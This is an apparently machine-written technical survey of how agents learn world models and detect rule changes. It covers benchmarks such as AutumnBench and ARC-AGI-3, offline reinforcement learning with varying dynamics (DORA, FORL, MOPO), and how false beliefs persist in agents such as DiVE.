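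Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, test detection more directly. In their procedure, WorldTest, an agent first explores an environment without reward and may reset it any number of times. It then has to use what it learned to complete a task in an altered version of that environment.

AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble Atari games, and others simulate things such as plant growth. Each world has three tasks, for a total of 129. In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent sees a partly hidden sequence of frames and picks the missing part of the last one from six options. In *planning*, it has to get part of the grid into a given arrangement. In *change detection*, a rule changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to report the earliest step at which this happens. It gets full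 credit for the exact step, partial credit for a later one and none for an earlier one.

The change-detection score is close to a measure of detection delay, but the test differs from an unannounced overnight change in two ways. The agent knows before it starts exploring that it will have to look for a change, whereas a robot on its ordinary rounds gets no warning. The change also happens within a run, so the agent can compare what it sees with events a few steps earlier.

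Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. Their human baseline beat the models in every environment and on all three types of task, but their method exaggerates the gap. They collected 20 human attempts at each problem and used the 80th-percentile score, because many participants seemed to make little effort. Each model had one attempt. If every participant had an even chance of solving a problem scored as right or wrong, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least five of the 20 solved it, which is enough for a perfect score at the 80th percentile. A model with the same ability would solve half of such problems. The baseline is therefore closer to a good participant's performance than to a typical one's.

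The data on how people and models explored do not depend on this choice of score. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of the distinct actions people used. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%, and Claude never reset the environment in 31 of the 43 worlds. People also tended to repeat similar actions before and after a reset, which is how one would check whether an action still has the same effect. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people use resets as experiments, though they note that their data don't show that resets caused the higher scores.

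Models often noted in their written reasoning that what they saw in the test contradicted a rule they had learned while exploring, but still used the old rule for their prediction. This was especially common in masked-frame prediction. Noting a contradiction therefore does not show that an agent has adapted, so an evaluator also has to check what the agent predicts or does next.

### Newer models in unfamiliar games

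Results for models from 2025 may be a poor guide to current ones. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, gives some idea of how much has changed. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation calibrated the games' difficulty with human participants, who can solve all of them. It says agents can't memorise the games because some remain hidden. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the technology news site The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. The best score was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper.

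In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the score to use for like-for-like comparisons. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a game and determines what the model can remember between calls. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it selects. A second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long histories. With it, Astra scored 98.6% at the same reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one.

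OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. An agent that recovers slowly after a rule change may therefore be limited by the harness's memory rather than by the model. Evaluators should vary what the harness keeps before attributing slow recovery to the model.

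ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It reported that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. This is strong evidence that a current model can build a useful world model from little experience. AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3 use different games and scores, so the result does not show how well Astra would detect changes. But given this result, the weak exploration of the 2025 models is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

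### What unfamiliar games do not test

An agent in an unfamiliar game has few established beliefs to give up, and its uncertainty about the rules gives it a reason to explore. An agent that has found diamonds in the grey rock for fifty episodes has no such reason in the fifty-first. So success at learning new rules is only indirect evidence that an agent would check an old rule that has always worked.

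The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also closed and deterministic. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation itself gave this as one reason for caution about Astra's result. In a deterministic game, one unexpected outcome can disprove a rule, but the robot on the polished floor would need dozens of moves to distinguish a real change from bad luck. AutumnBench, however, includes chance in 17 of its 43 worlds. The models did better in those worlds than in the deterministic ones, while the human baseline was about the same in both.

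Neither Mars nor AutumnBench returns an agent to the old rules after it has adapted to new ones, so neither measures how much of its earlier ability it has lost. An agent could overwrite what it knew and still do well on both benchmarks, then fail when the old conditions return, as when the polish on the warehouse floor wears off.

How readily an agent should check for a rule change also depends on how often the rules change, and a test with a change in every run can't measure this. In the invented series, the robot delivered 140 fewer bins than the control over the eight slippery shifts. Suppose it could avoid that loss by testing the floor before every shift, with each test reducing deliveries by one bin. If the floor changes once in 30 shifts, the tests reduce deliveries by 30 bins and prevent a loss of up to 140. If it changes once in 200 shifts, they reduce deliveries by 200 bins to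 prevent the same loss, so the robot does better not to test before every shift.

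## Learning dynamics from recorded data when the rules vary

In offline learning, a model has only recorded data and can't gather its own evidence about the rules, as a robot can by testing the floor before a shift. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, hope that such methods will turn large existing datasets into decision-making systems for healthcare, education and robotics. The usual difficulty is that the learned policy reaches situations that the policy that produced the recordings did not, which *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls distributional shift. When the rules vary, recordings can also mislead a model about situations they cover thousands of times.

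### One door and two sets of recordings

Suppose there are 100 recorded episodes of a robot in front of a door. In 50 of them, pushing opens the door. In the other 50, the door is locked and pushing does nothing. The door looks the same whether or not it is locked, and the lock does not change during an episode.

Suppose first that the robot's operator didn't know about the lock and pushed at random, and that about half of the recorded pushes succeeded. Like a model trained on both versions of the hammer game, a model that pools these episodes and ignores history will give every push a 0.5 chance of opening the door, which is wrong whether the door is locked or unlocked.

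Now suppose the operator knew whether the door was locked and pushed only when it would open. Every recorded push succeeds, so the model learns that pushing always works. That prediction is right in the half of new episodes where the door is unlocked and wrong in the rest. More recordings from the same operator would make the model more confident without correcting the error.

The share of recorded pushes that succeed depends on the operator's behavior as well as on the door. If the operator pushes with probability p when the door is unlocked and q when it is locked, that share is p/(p + q). For example, an operator who pushes 90% of unlocked doors and 10% of locked ones succeeds in 90% of recorded pushes.

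To see how these errors affect the robot's return, suppose that opening the door with the first action gives a reward of 1, going straight to a side entrance gives 0.6, and each step of delay multiplies either reward by 0.9. In the model with a 0.5 chance, each push is an independent coin toss, so the plan "push until the door opens" has a value of V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, or about 0.91. The robot therefore pushes, and if the door is locked, it keeps pushing until the episode ends. The model that learned from the informed operator leads to the same behaviour. With either model, the real average return is 0.5, less than the 0.6 the robot would get by going straight to the side entrance.

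With a model that also takes the current episode's history as input, the robot can find out from one push whether pushing works in that episode. If the push fails, the robot goes round and earns 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so its average return is 0.77. A model can learn to use the history this way from the random operator's recordings, as long as some of them contain a failed push followed by another attempt. The informed operator's recordings contain no failed pushes, so a model trained on them has no basis for predicting what happens after one, however much history it is given.

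### What the recordings must contain

Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar call this problem *MDP ambiguity* in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020). Recordings from two environments are ambiguous if two different policies acting in a single environment could have produced both sets. No model can then distinguish the environments, even with infinite data. The informed operator's recordings fit a world in which the door always opens and the operator sometimes chooses not to push.

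Dorfman and colleagues also prove that there is no ambiguity if, for every pair of environments, some state and action for which the rules differ appear in both sets of recordings. In the door example, that action is pushing the door, which the informed operator never does when it is locked. Labelling each episode with its building would not help, because the model would learn that nobody pushes the door in building B, but not what would happen if somebody did.

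Skilled agents tend to produce such recordings. In one of the paper's navigation tasks, each recorded agent learned to go straight to its own goal on a semicircle. A new agent that does not know where its goal is has to search along the semicircle, but the recordings mostly show agents going straight to a goal. One remedy, *policy replaying*, runs the policy from each environment in the other environments as well, so that the robot trained on an unlocked door also pushes a locked one. Another relabels existing recordings with the rewards of a different environment. This needs no new data, but it works only when the environments differ in rewards and not in dynamics.

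A little random behaviour can supply the missing failures. If the informed operator agreed to push in a randomly chosen tenth of the locked episodes, the 50 episodes would contain five failures on average, with only a 0.5% chance of none. A model that uses history could learn from these failures, but one that ignores history would hardly improve, because the pooled success rate would still be about 91%.

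The same problem appears in the study of cause and effect. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) describes a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind person who watches another colour-blind person will find that A works 60% of the time and B 40%, however often each button is pressed. Watching someone who may see the colours does not reveal these odds, because if that person always chose correctly, both buttons would seem to work every time. The light is a *confounder*, a hidden variable that influences both the action and its result.

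If the person being watched had reported the colour of the light, the learner could correct for it:

P(open | do(A)) = 0.6 × P(open | red, A) + 0.4 × P(open | green, A)

Here "do" marks an action that the learner chooses without seeing the light. The correction works only if the recordings include presses of each button under each colour. When nobody recorded the hidden variable, Gasse and colleagues add episodes that the learner collects itself, so their method is not purely offline. They fit one model with a hidden variable to both sources, with each episode labelled by its source. They prove that the method is correct and illustrate it on toy problems.

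Confounding can even reverse the apparent effect of an action. In another of their examples, human drivers brake when they see somebody waiting to cross, but the robot's narrower camera shows the person only once they step in front of the car. In the recordings, braking comes just before a person appears, so a naive robot might learn that it can avoid people by never braking. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an aggressive medical treatment that helps patients but is associated with poor outcomes in the records. This can happen if doctors reserve the treatment for the sickest patients. Recordings of people playing Atari games carry less of this risk, since players rarely have information beyond the game's screen and sound.

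Developers can check whether the rules changed before they pool their data. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops a statistical test of whether the rules behind a dataset stayed constant, and a method for finding when they changed. It uses health records of medical interns, including their mood, steps and sleep. But such a test can only find changes that left evidence in the data. If somebody locked the door after episode 50 and the informed operator stopped pushing, the recordings would show a change in the operator's behaviour but no push that contradicted the old rule.

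### Inferring the context from recent transitions

If the recordings do contain the necessary evidence, the most direct remedy is to give the model a summary of what has just happened. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020) do this in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An encoder g reads the last K actions and changes of state and compresses them into a short code z. A prediction network f then uses the code alongside the current state and action:

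z_t = g(last K transitions)

ŝ_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, z_t)

Training does not specify which physical property the encoder should represent. It favours codes that help predict several future steps and that help another network predict the current state from the next one. The method assumes that the context affected the last K transitions and has not changed since.

Lee and colleagues tested it on six simulated control tasks. Each episode randomly set a property such as mass or length, or disabled a random joint. They trained on one range of values and tested on values moderately or far outside it. The table shows average returns over five runs for four of the tasks. The basic model, PE-TS, is an ensemble of networks that does not take history as input.

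| Task | Model | Training range | Moderately outside | Far outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PE-TS | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 |
| HalfCheetah | PE-TS with context code | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 |
| Ant | PE-TS | 1,183 | 1,075 | 857 |
| Ant | PE-TS with context code | 2,848 | 2,121 | 1,201 |
| Crippled HalfCheetah | PE-TS | 1,847 | 1,917 | 1,228 |
| Crippled HalfCheetah | PE-TS with context code | 3,295 | 2,619 | 1,294 |
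| SlimHumanoid | PE-TS | 1,340 | 759 | 810 |
| SlimHumanoid | PE-TS with context code | 1,372 | 904 | 815 |

The code raised every average in the table, with a large gain for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. But far outside the training range, the gains on the last two tasks were only 5% and 1%, well within the spread between runs. In Ant, the model with the code kept 42% of its training-range return when tested far outside that range, compared with 72% for PE-TS alone. Its return was still higher, but much of its advantage was in contexts close to those it had trained on.

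Giving a model the recent history is not enough by itself. Lee and colleagues tested a plain network on HalfCheetah with dynamics moderately outside the training range. Its return was 1,027, but 761 when it also received recent transitions as input, without a separate encoder. They conclude that it helps to separate identifying the context from predicting the next state.

The agent in these experiments collected new data throughout training, using its own model to plan, rather than learning from fixed recordings. Like the operator who does not know about the lock, it did not know the context at the start of each episode, so it had to try much the same things with a heavy body as with a light one. Its failures went into the training data. Developers who work with recordings of skilled operators cannot count on those recordings to include such attempts and failures.

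### Separating the rules from the recorded policy

An encoder trained on recordings may learn to recognise the operator instead of the rules. If the operator pushed only unlocked doors, the push alone is enough to predict an open door, and the encoder can ignore what happens next. During a test, however, the robot chooses its own pushes, and its choice contains no information about the lock. Run and Ding write the correct update for the probability of a context ξ as

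P(ξ | history) ∝ P(ξ) × Π P_ξ(result | observation, action)

The product includes the probability of each observed result given the actions, but not the probability that the operator would choose each action. An encoder that recognises the operator in effect adds factors for the operator's choices, which are misleading when someone else chooses the actions.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) try to remove this influence in *Debiased Offline Representation Learning for Fast Online Adaptation in Non-stationary Dynamics*. Their method, DORA, trains an encoder to maximise

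I(Z; M) − β I(Z; A)

where I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Z is the code, M is the environment and A is the recorded policy's actions. The code should therefore reveal the environment but not the policy, and β sets the balance between the two aims.

Neither quantity is easy to calculate, so Zhang and colleagues use substitutes. To increase the first, training makes the codes of recordings from the same environment more similar and those from different environments less similar. To reduce the second, it penalises changes in the code when one more recorded step arrives, because that step includes an action chosen by the policy that produced the recordings. This penalty can also discourage useful changes, since the same step may include a failed push that ought to change the code. They adjust β for each task. An offline learning algorithm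 then trains a policy that receives the code as an extra input. DORA does not learn to predict the next state, but a world model with an encoder would face the same problem.

The tests used six simulated robot tasks in which gravity, damping or body mass varied. For each training environment, the researchers trained a separate agent and kept 200,000 transitions from its training, or 40,000 for the pendulum. All the methods compared inferred the context from the last eight steps. One test kept the dynamics fixed and within the training range, while another changed them every 50 steps and let them go up to 20% outside that range. The table gives normalised returns, averaged over five runs.

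| Task | Fixed dynamics: DORA | Fixed dynamics: best other method | Changing dynamics: DORA | Changing dynamics: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, gravity | 86.3 | 78.2 | 71.6 | 65.4 |
| Pendulum, gravity | 100.1 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 85.9 |
| Walker, gravity | 66.9 | 52.8 | 40.5 | 33.6 |
| Hopper, gravity | 74.7 | 78.7 | 49.7 | 54.3 |
| Cheetah, damping | 97.9 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 80.7 |
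| Cheetah, body mass | 61.6 | 56.2 | 60.1 | 54.0 |

DORA did best in five of the six tasks in both tests, though most of its leads were smaller than the spread between runs. Two further checks give more direct evidence that the penalty works. Removing it lowered returns in all three tasks where the researchers tried it. When they trained imitations of several recorded policies and ran them in new environments, DORA's codes grouped the resulting episodes by environment, not by policy.

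The method needs labels that show which recordings come from the same environment, and the recordings must satisfy something like Dorfman and colleagues' condition. Those used in the experiments probably did, because data from an agent's training usually include clumsy early attempts. In the informed operator's recordings, the two cases differ only in whether the operator pushed, so removing the operator's influence from the code would leave no way to tell them apart.

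Zhang and colleagues designed DORA for dynamics that change within an episode, so it uses a short history. When the dynamics change only between episodes, a longer history can be worth keeping. On the polished floor, a robot that began with even odds that the dynamics had changed needed about 20 moves to be fairly sure, so a window of eight steps would often be too short. A change in gravity affects every step and is much easier to detect.

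### Predicting the context before an episode begins

A robot may have to fail before it can infer the context from the current episode. Suppose a failed push now sets off an alarm and ends the episode. A robot with no other information should always go round, for a return of 0.6. But if the lock stays the same from one episode to the next nine times out of ten, and the robot learns after each episode whether the door was locked, it can push after an unlocked episode and go round after a locked one. Its average return is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. If the lock stayed the same only six times out of ten, pushing after an unlocked episode would return 0.6 on average, the same as going round, so knowing the previous state of the lock would not help.

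Xie and colleagues' dynamic-parameter model describes this kind of persistence. To exploit it offline, a developer can train an encoder to turn each recorded episode into a code, and then train another network to predict the next episode's code from the previous ones. An offline algorithm learns a policy that takes the code as an input, and during a test the policy receives the predicted code instead. The recordings must stay in order and show which robot or building they came from, because the network can't learn how the context evolves from shuffled episodes. If the context changes almost at random, the current episode is a better guide to it than the earlier ones.

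Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, also make forecasts from one episode to the next, but in their tests the observations change while the dynamics stay the same. A fixed, unknown offset shifts the agent's readings of its own state throughout an episode, as if someone had knocked the warehouse robot's camera out of alignment overnight. The training recordings contain no such offsets.

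The FORL system combines a pretrained forecasting model with a generative model trained on the recordings. The first predicts the new offset from past offsets, which become known only after a delay. The second proposes positions that fit the agent's recent movements. For example, if the agent moves three steps north and hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. The offset doesn't affect the measured movements because it cancels out when one reading is subtracted from the next. For each coordinate, FORL then picks the forecast closest to one of the proposed positions.

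Ada and colleagues took their offsets from five real-world time-series datasets. In a medium-sized maze, the average score was 10.0 for a policy with no correction, 37.2 with the forecast alone and 74.1 with FORL. In a larger maze, the scores were 3.5, 7.1 and 38.8. The gain was much smaller in a simulated kitchen, where the scores were 13.8, 18.1 and 21.3.

FORL depends on the dynamics staying as they were in the recordings. If a push on the wheels no longer moved the robot the usual distance, the proposed positions would be wrong, so these results do not show that offline learning works when the rules change. They do suggest a way to tell a constant sensor offset from a slippery floor, since only the slippery floor changes the differences between readings.

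### Learning from whole histories

Run and Ding survey agents that adapt *in context*: their trained parameters stay fixed, and only the history they receive as input changes. One way to build such an agent is *algorithm distillation*, which trains a sequence model on the complete learning histories of other agents. Unlike recordings of agents that are already experts, these histories include early failures and the changes in behaviour that followed. For instance, a history might show an agent pushing the locked door without success, trying the side entrance, and going straight there from then on.

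A sequence model can still ignore its history, or use it badly. Run and Ding suggest testing for this by pairing the same observation with different histories. The agent's actions should change in the way the histories imply, and its results should improve. For example, a robot at the door should go round if its history contains a failed push. A developer who has only the informed operator's recordings can write such a history by hand and see what the model predicts next. If it still predicts that a push will open the door, it has learned to associate pushing with success and is ignoring the failed push.

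For agents that keep their history across episodes, Run and Ding call an item in the history *valid* if including it leads to better decisions now than leaving it out. Validity does not depend on age alone, since a week-old memory of a locked door becomes useful again if someone relocks the door. If every training history comes from an environment with constant rules, training does not teach the model to discard old evidence. The training histories therefore need to include the kinds of changes the agent will face.

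### Why pessimism need not help

Offline methods usually protect against errors in the model with pessimism, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers pessimistic planning alongside model-based offline learning. Two early examples, MOPO and MOReL, both date from 2020. Each trains several networks on the same recordings. MOPO then lowers the predicted reward r̂ of an uncertain action:

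r̃(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − λ u(s,a)

Here u is the largest spread that any of the networks predicts for the outcome, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. MOReL compares the networks' predictions and, if they differ by more than a set amount, treats the action as leading to a final state with a very low reward. Both methods keep the agent close to what the recordings cover.

With the informed operator's recordings, every network learns from 50 pushes that all opened the door. The networks agree and predict almost no spread, so neither method penalises pushing. The penalties are meant to detect a shortage of data, but here the data are plentiful but misleading. The same happens if all the recorded doors were unlocked and somebody locks one later. The robot's model is still certain that a push will open the door, because the place and the door are familiar, but the door stays shut.

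MOReL and MOPO give different results on the random operator's recordings. The networks all predict a 0.5 chance of success, so MOReL detects no disagreement. MOPO's predicted spread is about 0.5, the standard deviation of a coin toss scored 0 or 1. With λ = 1, the penalty cancels the expected reward of a push, so the robot goes round and earns 0.6, more than the 0.5 it would earn by pushing forever. But the penalty also discourages the single push that would reveal whether the door is locked and raise the robot's average return to 0.77.

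Pessimism can help when a changed rule takes the agent somewhere unfamiliar. A robot on a polished floor might slide into a part of the aisle that no recording covers. The networks' predictions for that area would probably differ, and the penalty would steer the robot back to areas the recordings cover.

Ada and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect evidence on a related kind of caution, training an agent to withstand disturbed observations. They tested RORL, an offline algorithm designed for this, in the larger maze with shifted readings. Alone, it scored 2.8, no better than two ordinary offline algorithms, which scored 3.5 and 3.0. With FORL estimating the hidden offset, RORL scored 71.9 and the ordinary algorithms scored 38.8 and 34.4. Robust training helped here only when the agent also had an estimate of the offset.

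### Contexts outside the recorded range

The remedies can work slightly beyond the recorded range when the context is a quantity such as gravity or mass, because a small change in such a quantity usually changes its effect only slightly. In the Hopper task, DORA's return fell by 4.2% when gravity was up to 20% outside the training range, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. Lee and colleagues found that PE-TS's prediction errors grew quickly once a robot's mass left the training range, while their context-aware model's errors remained tolerable. The context-aware model's returns still fell sharply at the most extreme values.

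A new kind of rule lacks this continuity. Suppose a stiff door opens only on the second push. A model trained on unlocked and locked doors will classify it as locked after one failed push. The robot then goes round and earns 0.54, when another push would have earned 0.9. The encoder has no code for a stiff door, so it uses the code for the most similar door in its training data. A network that forecasts codes has the same limitation, because its training histories contain no stiff doors. An in-context agent might try a second push if its training covered enough different kinds of obstacle, but a developer would have to test this. Dorfman and colleagues avoid the question by assuming that new environments come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

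Learning causes instead of correlations does not remove the limit either. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* argues that a policy based only on causal predictors is inherently robust to shifts in the data. This is plausible when the shift affects how often each situation occurs or which actions people tend to take in it. But a shift can also change the effect of a cause, as when locking a door stops a push from opening it.

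Developers can measure part of this weakness without new recordings by holding back some of the recorded contexts. If the recordings cover slip probabilities from 0 to 20%, they can train on those below 10% and test predictions on the rest. A sharp rise in error would be a reason not to use the model on floors more slippery than any in the recordings. A small rise would suggest that the model may cope with slightly more slippery floors, but this test doesn't measure how well it would predict a stiff door.

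## How false beliefs enter an agent's model and persist

A robot that treats a stiff door as locked has a *false belief*, which is a rule in its model, written or implicit, that does not hold in the current episode. Developers can look for such beliefs and correct them, but they need to know how each one entered the model and why later experience did not remove it. False beliefs are easiest to study in agents that write their rules in plain language, because a person can check each rule against the game.

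### Learning rules from ten demonstrations

DiVE (Discover, Verify and Evolve) is an agent of this kind. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2024) built all three of its parts on the language model GPT-4o, as they describe in *Enhancing Agent Learning through World Dynamics Modeling*.

Before play, a program turns recordings of human players into text. The *discoverer* samples moments when an action succeeded and prompts the language model to identify what they have in common, such as which materials the player used up and what stood in front of them. Each answer becomes a candidate rule, for example that placing a stone uses up one stone. The *verifier* discards any candidate that doesn't hold throughout a sample of the recordings or that conflicts with a rule already accepted. During play, the *evolver* combines the surviving rules into strategies for the current situation. For example, it can infer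 from the rules about stones that a placed stone will keep zombies away from the player.

With ten demonstrations, DiVE scored 35.9% in Crafter, compared with 14.5% for DreamerV3 and 50.5% for human experts. Its average reward, 14.5, was about the same as the experts' 14.3. The comparison with DreamerV3 is uneven because DiVE had demonstrations, a text description of the screen and whatever GPT-4o knew about similar games. Removing parts of DiVE shows more clearly what the rules contribute.

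| Version of DiVE | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35.9% | 14.5 |
| Without the evolver | 21.1% | 11.3 |
| Without the verifier | 9.8% | 10.1 |
| Without the verifier and evolver | 11.5% | 8.3 |
| Without all three parts | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| Without all three parts, but with rules written by people | 34.2% | 14.5 |

The evolver added 14.8 points to the score when the verifier had checked the rules, but nothing when the rules were unchecked. A strategy derived from a false rule is likely to be wrong too, so reasoning from unchecked rules spreads their errors.

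Without the evolver, DiVE scored 21.1% with its learned rules and 34.2% with human-written ones, which suggests that the learned rules still had errors or gaps. The 21.1% varied a lot between runs, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Sun and colleagues take the similar scores of complete DiVE and the version with human-written rules as evidence that DiVE learns its rules well, but only complete DiVE had the evolver.

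### Three kinds of false rule

Defeating a zombie in Crafter gives the player no items and no health. Sun and colleagues use this fact to illustrate three kinds of false rule that the discoverer may produce. A *confounder* can lead to the rule that defeating a zombie restores a health point, because the player's health happened to rise at the same moment. A rule that the zombie drops wood is an *in-domain hallucination*, since wood exists in Crafter but cannot come from a fight. A rule that the zombie drops a bone is an *out-of-domain hallucination*, since Crafter has no bones. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the invented rules come from Minecraft facts that the language model has memorised.

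The recordings contradict both hallucinations, since no zombie in them drops wood or bones. A coincidence is harder to rule out. If health rises during one recorded fight in five, the chance that it rises in all five sampled fights is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. But if the player usually fights soon after eating, so that health rises in four fights out of five, the false rule passes the same check 33% of the time. If health rose in every recorded fight, the error could not be detected from any number of these recordings.

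Another test used MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. The Wand of Death normally kills monsters, but Sun and colleagues altered one task so that the wand froze lava, letting the player cross. From a demonstration, the discoverer concluded that the wand removes walls, and the verifier rejected this rule. This correction was useful, but it did not by itself supply the true rule, and Sun and colleagues do not report how often the agent then crossed the lava.

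### Rules that used to be true

The demonstration with the wand came from the altered task, so the recordings and the task followed the same rules. The experiment shows that the verifier can reject a false explanation of an unusual event, but not that it can detect a change made after the recordings. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that if the dynamics change across episodes, rules learned offline may adapt poorly, bias the agent's understanding and hinder its strategies, but they did not measure this effect.

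The verifier cannot detect such a change, because it compares rules only with old recordings. If the grey rock gave a diamond in every recorded episode of the hammer game, the rule "grey rock gives diamond" will pass the check both before and after the rocks swap contents.

Parts of DiVE's design could also preserve the old rule. Suppose a table used to require four pieces of wood and now requires one. Before choosing an action, DiVE removes any that its rules classify as infeasible, so an agent with one piece of wood would never try to make a table. If developers added a recording of somebody making a table from one piece, the verifier might reject the new rule because it conflicts with the old one. If the requirement rose to six instead, the agent would try with four and fail, but the discoverer samples only successful actions when it looks for rules about actions. One would expect these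 problems from the design, but nobody observed them in the experiments.

### How many contradictions it takes

Even an agent that learns from every new result may be slow to abandon an old rule. Suppose striking the grey rock has produced a diamond 200 times in a row. An agent that assumes a fixed success rate, and initially considers every rate equally likely, estimates that rate as

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

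After 200 successes, the estimate is 201/202, or 99.5%. If the rock now gives dust every time, the estimate after k failures is 201/(202 + k). It is still 99.0% after one failure and 90.5% after 20, and it falls to 50% only after 200. The calculation is correct if the success rate is fixed, but it gives a success from months ago the same weight as a failure today.

Now suppose the agent allows a 2% chance that the rule has changed since the last episode. If the rule is unchanged, a strike still fails 1% of the time by accident, and if it has changed, every strike fails. After one failure,

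P(changed | failure) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.67

After a second failure in the same episode, 0.01² replaces 0.01 in the calculation, and the probability that the rule no longer holds rises above 99%. The 200 successes help the agent estimate how reliable the rule was, but they do not outweigh evidence that it has stopped applying.

The number of failures an agent needs before it concludes that a rule has changed depends only weakly on how common it thinks changes are. With a prior chance of 0.01% instead of 2%, the probability of a change is about 1% after one failure, 50% after two and 99% after three. But if the agent gives change a probability of exactly zero, no number of failures will change its mind. Noise also raises the number of failures needed. If an unchanged rule fails 10% of the time, an agent that starts at 2% reaches only 17% after one failure and needs three to reach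 95%.

Language models may not follow either calculation. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 cases in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. In one, an agent sees a knife on a table and then goes looking for a knife. The researchers added yes-or-no questions about the situation to the agent's history and compared the model's preference for the two answers. Before acting, the agents had no strong preference. After acting but before seeing the result, they strongly favoured the wrong answer, and seeing the result shifted this preference only slightly.

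The agents succeeded more often when the researchers wrote the true state into the history, so many could act correctly once they had the right information. The researchers selected these cases because the agents had ignored an observation, so the cases do not show how common the problem is. They also concern the locations of objects, not the rules of the environment. In AutumnBench, models made a similar error about rules when they noted a contradiction and still used the old rule.

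### How an agent avoids the evidence

An agent can count only the contradictions it encounters, and these depend partly on its beliefs, because its beliefs affect which actions it takes. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates this problem with two stories. In the first, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. People begin to breed cobras for the money, some of the snakes escape, and the number of cobras rises. The result contradicts the governor's expectations, so he has reason to withdraw the bounty.

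In the second story, a tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise, convinced that the sun will not rise without it. Each sunrise is consistent with this belief. The tribe could refute it only by skipping the ritual, which they believe would be disastrous. Halpern and colleagues call such a combination of action and beliefs a *steady state*, meaning that the action is the best one according to the agent's beliefs and its results give the agent no reason to revise them.

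An agent that wrongly believes an action works will probably try it and discover the error, but one that wrongly believes an action fails will avoid it, so its records will contain nothing that contradicts the belief. The informed operator's recordings likewise contained no pushes on locked doors. Here, though, the agent's own policy creates the gap, and retraining on the agent's records would preserve the false belief.

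In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) found lasting false beliefs in the notes of language-model agents. They left 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours each without assigning them a task. The island and the model's conversation reset every hour, but the agents kept their written notes. One agent wrote, falsely, that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers in five one-hour trials.

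Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform, and it never stood on one during its 30 hours or in the later tests. A third had recorded as a fact that it could not place a large rock. It later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the island's highest point. The new attempt corrected the belief, but the agent's notes had included no guidance on when to retry. Agents rarely deleted notes. Their notes still helped on balance. In one test, agents with 30 hours of experience put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest point, compared with 3.5 for newcomers.

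Contradictory evidence does not always lead an agent to the truth either. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, an agent is certain that one of two options succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but does not know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. If the agent keeps choosing one option, the results convince it that the other must be better. It switches, gets the same results and eventually switches back. This continues forever because the agent never considers that the two options might be equally good.

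Halpern and colleagues assume that the true rules never change. If the rules can change, an agent can end up in a false steady state without making any new mistake. It may avoid an action because of an accurate rule, then continue to avoid it after the rule becomes false.

### Causal confusion

An agent's own actions can also produce a cue that appears to justify those actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studied this in agents that learn to copy an expert. Suppose such an agent learns to drive from video in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the agent may learn to brake when the light is on and to ignore pedestrians. On the road, the light is off, so the agent does not brake, and the light stays off as a result.

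Ordinary accuracy tests can miss that a driving program has only learned to repeat the previous action. Suppose the expert driver it imitates switches between braking and not braking only once in 20 steps. A program that always repeats the previous action will predict the expert correctly 95% of the time, because the recordings supply the expert's previous action at every step. On the road, the program repeats its own previous action, so if it starts without braking, it will never brake.

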